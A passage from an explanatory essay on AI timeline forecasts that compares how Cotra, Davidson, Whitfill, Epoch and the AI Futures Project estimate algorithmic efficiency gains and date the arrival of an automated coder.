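The four-year delay depends on their assumption that efficiency gains follow the compute spent on experiments. They found that adding human researchers as a second input makes little difference, but the delay would be much shorter if efficiency didn't depend on compute at all. In their data, efficiency supplied about 48% of the past growth in effective compute. The slowdown begins around 2028, and the last stretch to month-long tasks takes about five years in their forecast, compared with about one year on the old trend.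 Progress over that stretch is therefore a fifth as fast. If only the contribution of physical compute fell to a fifth and efficiency kept improving at its old rate, the overall pace would fall to about 59%. The stretch would then take 1.7 years, and the delay would be less than a year. These estimates are rough because they rely on dates rounded to whole years.

Some evidence supports their version. They estimate that the horizon rises by 0.454% for every 1% rise in effective compute, and Ho and Whitfill's calibration from OpenAI's growth puts r at about 0.95. Multiplying 0.454 by 1 + 0.95 gives a predicted rise in the horizon of about 0.89% for every 1% rise in total research and training compute. The observed figure is close to 1%, because OpenAI's horizon and compute grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. An efficiency rate of 10 would imply an r of 2 and a predicted rise of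 1.36%, which is further from the observed figure, so the comparison favours a rate nearer to 3. However, the 0.454 estimate comes from only two families of models, and the compute record involves guesses about which chips OpenAI used.

The delay could also be longer than four years. Whitfill and colleagues treat their main result as a lower bound if returns to compute are diminishing, and they saw hints of this in their largest models. They also say their forecasting model applies only until a software-driven acceleration begins.

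### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. The main milestone in its timeline model was the superhuman coder, an AI system that could do the work of a company's best programmers, faster and in many copies. One version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizon to the length such a coder would need. With median settings, it gave an arrival date of January 2027 if each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the last, and September 2028 if the doubling time stayed constant.

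The forecasters still needed an efficiency rate to predict what would happen if the growth of compute or research changed. In May 2025, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated it at about 6.3-fold a year. He combined several published estimates and rough comparisons between models to get about 4-fold, then increased the logarithm of that rate by a third to allow for methods that help more in larger training runs (4 to the power 4/3 is about 6.3). With physical compute growing 4.5-fold a year, efficiency accounted for 55% of the growth in effective compute. He was very unsure how large the adjustment for scale should be.

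The group replaced this model in December 2025. The new version gave December 2031 for the superhuman coder, five years after the earlier result of January 2027. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the change as follows:

| Reason for the later date | Approximate effect |
|---|---|
| Less benefit from AI in research before the milestone | 2 years |
| Updated settings, mostly for the time horizon trend | 1 year |
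| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments as a separate limit on research | 1 year |

The largest item partly corrects a mistake about how efficiency responds to research. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency doubled for as long as the help lasted, so growth of 3 times a year became 9 times a year. In Jones's law with an r of 1, doubling research input once also speeds up growth at first, but ideas become harder to find and growth returns to its old rate. Efficiency ends up only twice as high as it would have been, a lead of about eight months at 3 times a year. Two forecasters could therefore agree on today's rate of efficiency growth and still disagree by years about when AI will be able to write software without people.

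The December model uses a new milestone, the automated coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters extrapolate the time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs, then simulate how compute, staff and AI assistance bring developers to that level. They consider benchmark trends better evidence for this threshold than comparisons with the brain.

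The forecasters' own checks show that their dates depend heavily on the shape of the trend. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found that assuming a constant doubling time instead of a shrinking one delayed his date for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models brought the date back to 2030. The argument for shrinking doubling times is that AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, at which point its time horizon would be infinite. The data so far aren't enough to tell whether doubling times have already started to shrink.

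AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had assumed that the time horizon doubles every 5.5 months. After METR revised its measurements and tested new models, Kokotajlo cut the doubling time to 4 months and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

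The update doesn't give each change's share of the shift in Kokotajlo's forecast, but a simple extrapolation with constant doubling times provides a rough split. Cutting the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months shortens a four-year wait by about 13 months. Lowering the required time horizon to a third of its earlier value removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. Together, these changes account for the whole shift, and neither is a new estimate of algorithmic efficiency.

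### Coding speed-up and revenue as anchors

In August 2026, AI Futures Project added two more ways of setting the threshold. The forecasters had become unhappy with the time horizon because they didn't know what length of task an automated coder would have to manage, or whether any finite length would be enough. Kokotajlo had earlier asked whether a one-month time horizon might be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Those differ by a factor of 1,200, or about ten doublings, so choosing one over the other moves the forecast date by 3.4 years even at four months per doubling.

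The method they now trust most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. A factor of 1 means no help, so they assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that points to an automated coder in May 2028.

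The project provides a calculator for trying other values. Applying the same formula to some of the figures that it discusses gives these dates:

| Speed-up now | Doubling time (months) | Speed-up required | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 | 20 | spring 2030 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | autumn 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 20 | late 2027 |
| 2 | 5 | 32 | September 2028 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. It comes from a METR study that probably underestimated the benefit, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The figure of 4 comes from an Anthropic staff survey, which probably overestimates the benefit. The requirement of 32 is the median result of the full model. These dates span about two and a half years, a narrower range than in the earlier forecasts, but the current speed-up is still largely a matter of opinion.

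The other new anchor is the revenue of the leading AI company, which has risen about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is easier to observe than a speed-up but less directly related to coding. It also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers.

All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the methods share the same projections of compute and research, and the same people chose the settings for each. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose the values before seeing the results, but Lifland had already seen the results of the simple speed-up calculation when he chose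 his values for it.

The August update made the group's dates slightly earlier overall. Brendan Halstead, its third author, thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. All these dates now assume that development goes as fast as technology allows, with no government action to slow it.

### Whether a capability trend avoids the measurement problem

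A forecast based on a capability trend does not depend on the efficiency rate as long as compute and research keep growing as before. Cotra could not have made her error in such a forecast. She fixed the threshold first, and her model would not have required her to revise it when progress turned out to be faster.

But the AI Futures forecasters expect conditions to change. Their model has compute growing more slowly and AI contributing more to research, and modeling either change requires splitting past progress between compute and software. The August version displays the Epoch Capabilities Index by default, starting at 161 and rising by 15 points a year. Suppose, for example, that physical compute has been growing fivefold a year and its growth slows to 1.5-fold. If the efficiency rate has been 3 and stays there, the index will then rise by about 8 points a year. If the rate has been 10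 and stays there, the index will rise by about 10 points a year. The two forecasts are identical until compute growth slows, then diverge by about 2 points a year.

The efficiency rate also matters after the automated coder arrives. AI researchers can improve software much faster than they can build chip factories, so the result depends on how much progress can come from software. In a check of the December model, the growth rate of efficiency in 2024 was one of several settings that could make the time from the automated coder to superintelligence longer than six and a half years. The group's main focus for this period is research taste, the ability to choose and interpret experiments. With median settings, and counting only improvements in taste, each doubling of the speed-up in research takes 20% longer than the last, whereas in the *AI 2027* model each doubling took about 30% less time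 than the one before.

AI assistance also makes the split harder to measure. AI Futures Project's earlier code treated the current pace of progress as if people had achieved it without AI help. The project dropped this assumption in August because it had begun to make effective compute appear to grow more slowly than it did. As a result, each increase in effective compute seemed to produce more capability than it did. Applying that inflated estimate to a future with even more AI assistance made the forecast dates too early.

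The forecasters also point out that effective compute has no meaning without a measure of capability, and a different measure would give a different efficiency rate. Anchoring a forecast on a trend therefore avoids this measurement problem in a short extrapolation but hides it in a long one. It also replaces some of the old uncertainty with uncertainty about which time horizon or speed-up would be enough, which is as much a problem of definition as of measurement.

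### Where the disagreement about dates comes from

The forecasts predict different events, so their dates aren't directly comparable. An automated coder could arrive years before AI that transforms or automates the economy. The table therefore gives the effect of a change within each forecast.

| Forecast | Threshold | Efficiency rate | Date | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | about 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | 1.3 | early 2050s | rate of 3: about 16 years earlier (recalculated) |
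| Davidson, 2023 | 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms | simulated, about 1.2 at first | 2040 | faster compute and efficiency: 5 years earlier; lower threshold: 8 years earlier |
| GATE, 2025 | compute based on the brain | simulated | 2034 | rates from 1.57 to 10: about 2037 to 2031 (crude recalculation) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | month-long tasks, half the time | 3.5, not needed for the date | 2033 | efficiency independent of compute: about 3 years earlier (recalculated) |
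| *AI 2027* model, April 2025 | superhuman coder | cancels until growth changes | January 2027 | constant doubling time: 20 months later |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | automated coder | simulated from research | late 2029 (Kokotajlo) | constant doubling time: 5 years later |

The efficiency rate accounts for most of the gap between Cotra's forecast and recent ones, although its share depends on the order of the corrections. In the simple version of her model, raising the efficiency rate to 3 first moves the date from 2053 to 2037, and raising compute growth to 3.6-fold a year then moves it to 2032. In the opposite order, compute growth moves the date to 2038 and efficiency then moves it to 2032. The first order is more realistic because the second requires compute to grow 3.6-fold a year for 18 years, a ten-billion-fold increase that no company could pay for.

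The efficiency rate explains much less of the movement in dates among the forecasts of 2025 and 2026. The largest share directly traceable to it is Crox's two or three years out of eleven. None of the five years between the *AI 2027* model and its successor came from a new measurement of the rate, and neither did the shift in Kokotajlo's median in early 2026. Those changes came from the treatment of AI assistance, the inputs to research, the pace of the time horizon trend and the level required. Forecasters now mostly use efficiency rates between about 3 and 6. That twofold spread is almost as large as the gap between Cotra's 1.3 and Epoch AI's 3, but it matters less when forecasters derive the threshold from a capability trend.

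Forecasters' rough agreement on gains of 3 to 6 times a year could still reflect a shared error. Epoch AI's review of the evidence found estimates from about 1.1 to 300 times a year once their margins of error are included, so the agreement is better evidence that forecasters have settled on similar figures than that anyone has measured the rate well. An error would matter much more for a date in the 2030s, after compute growth has slowed, or for the speed of progress once AI does most of the research, than for a milestone two years away on an unbroken trend.
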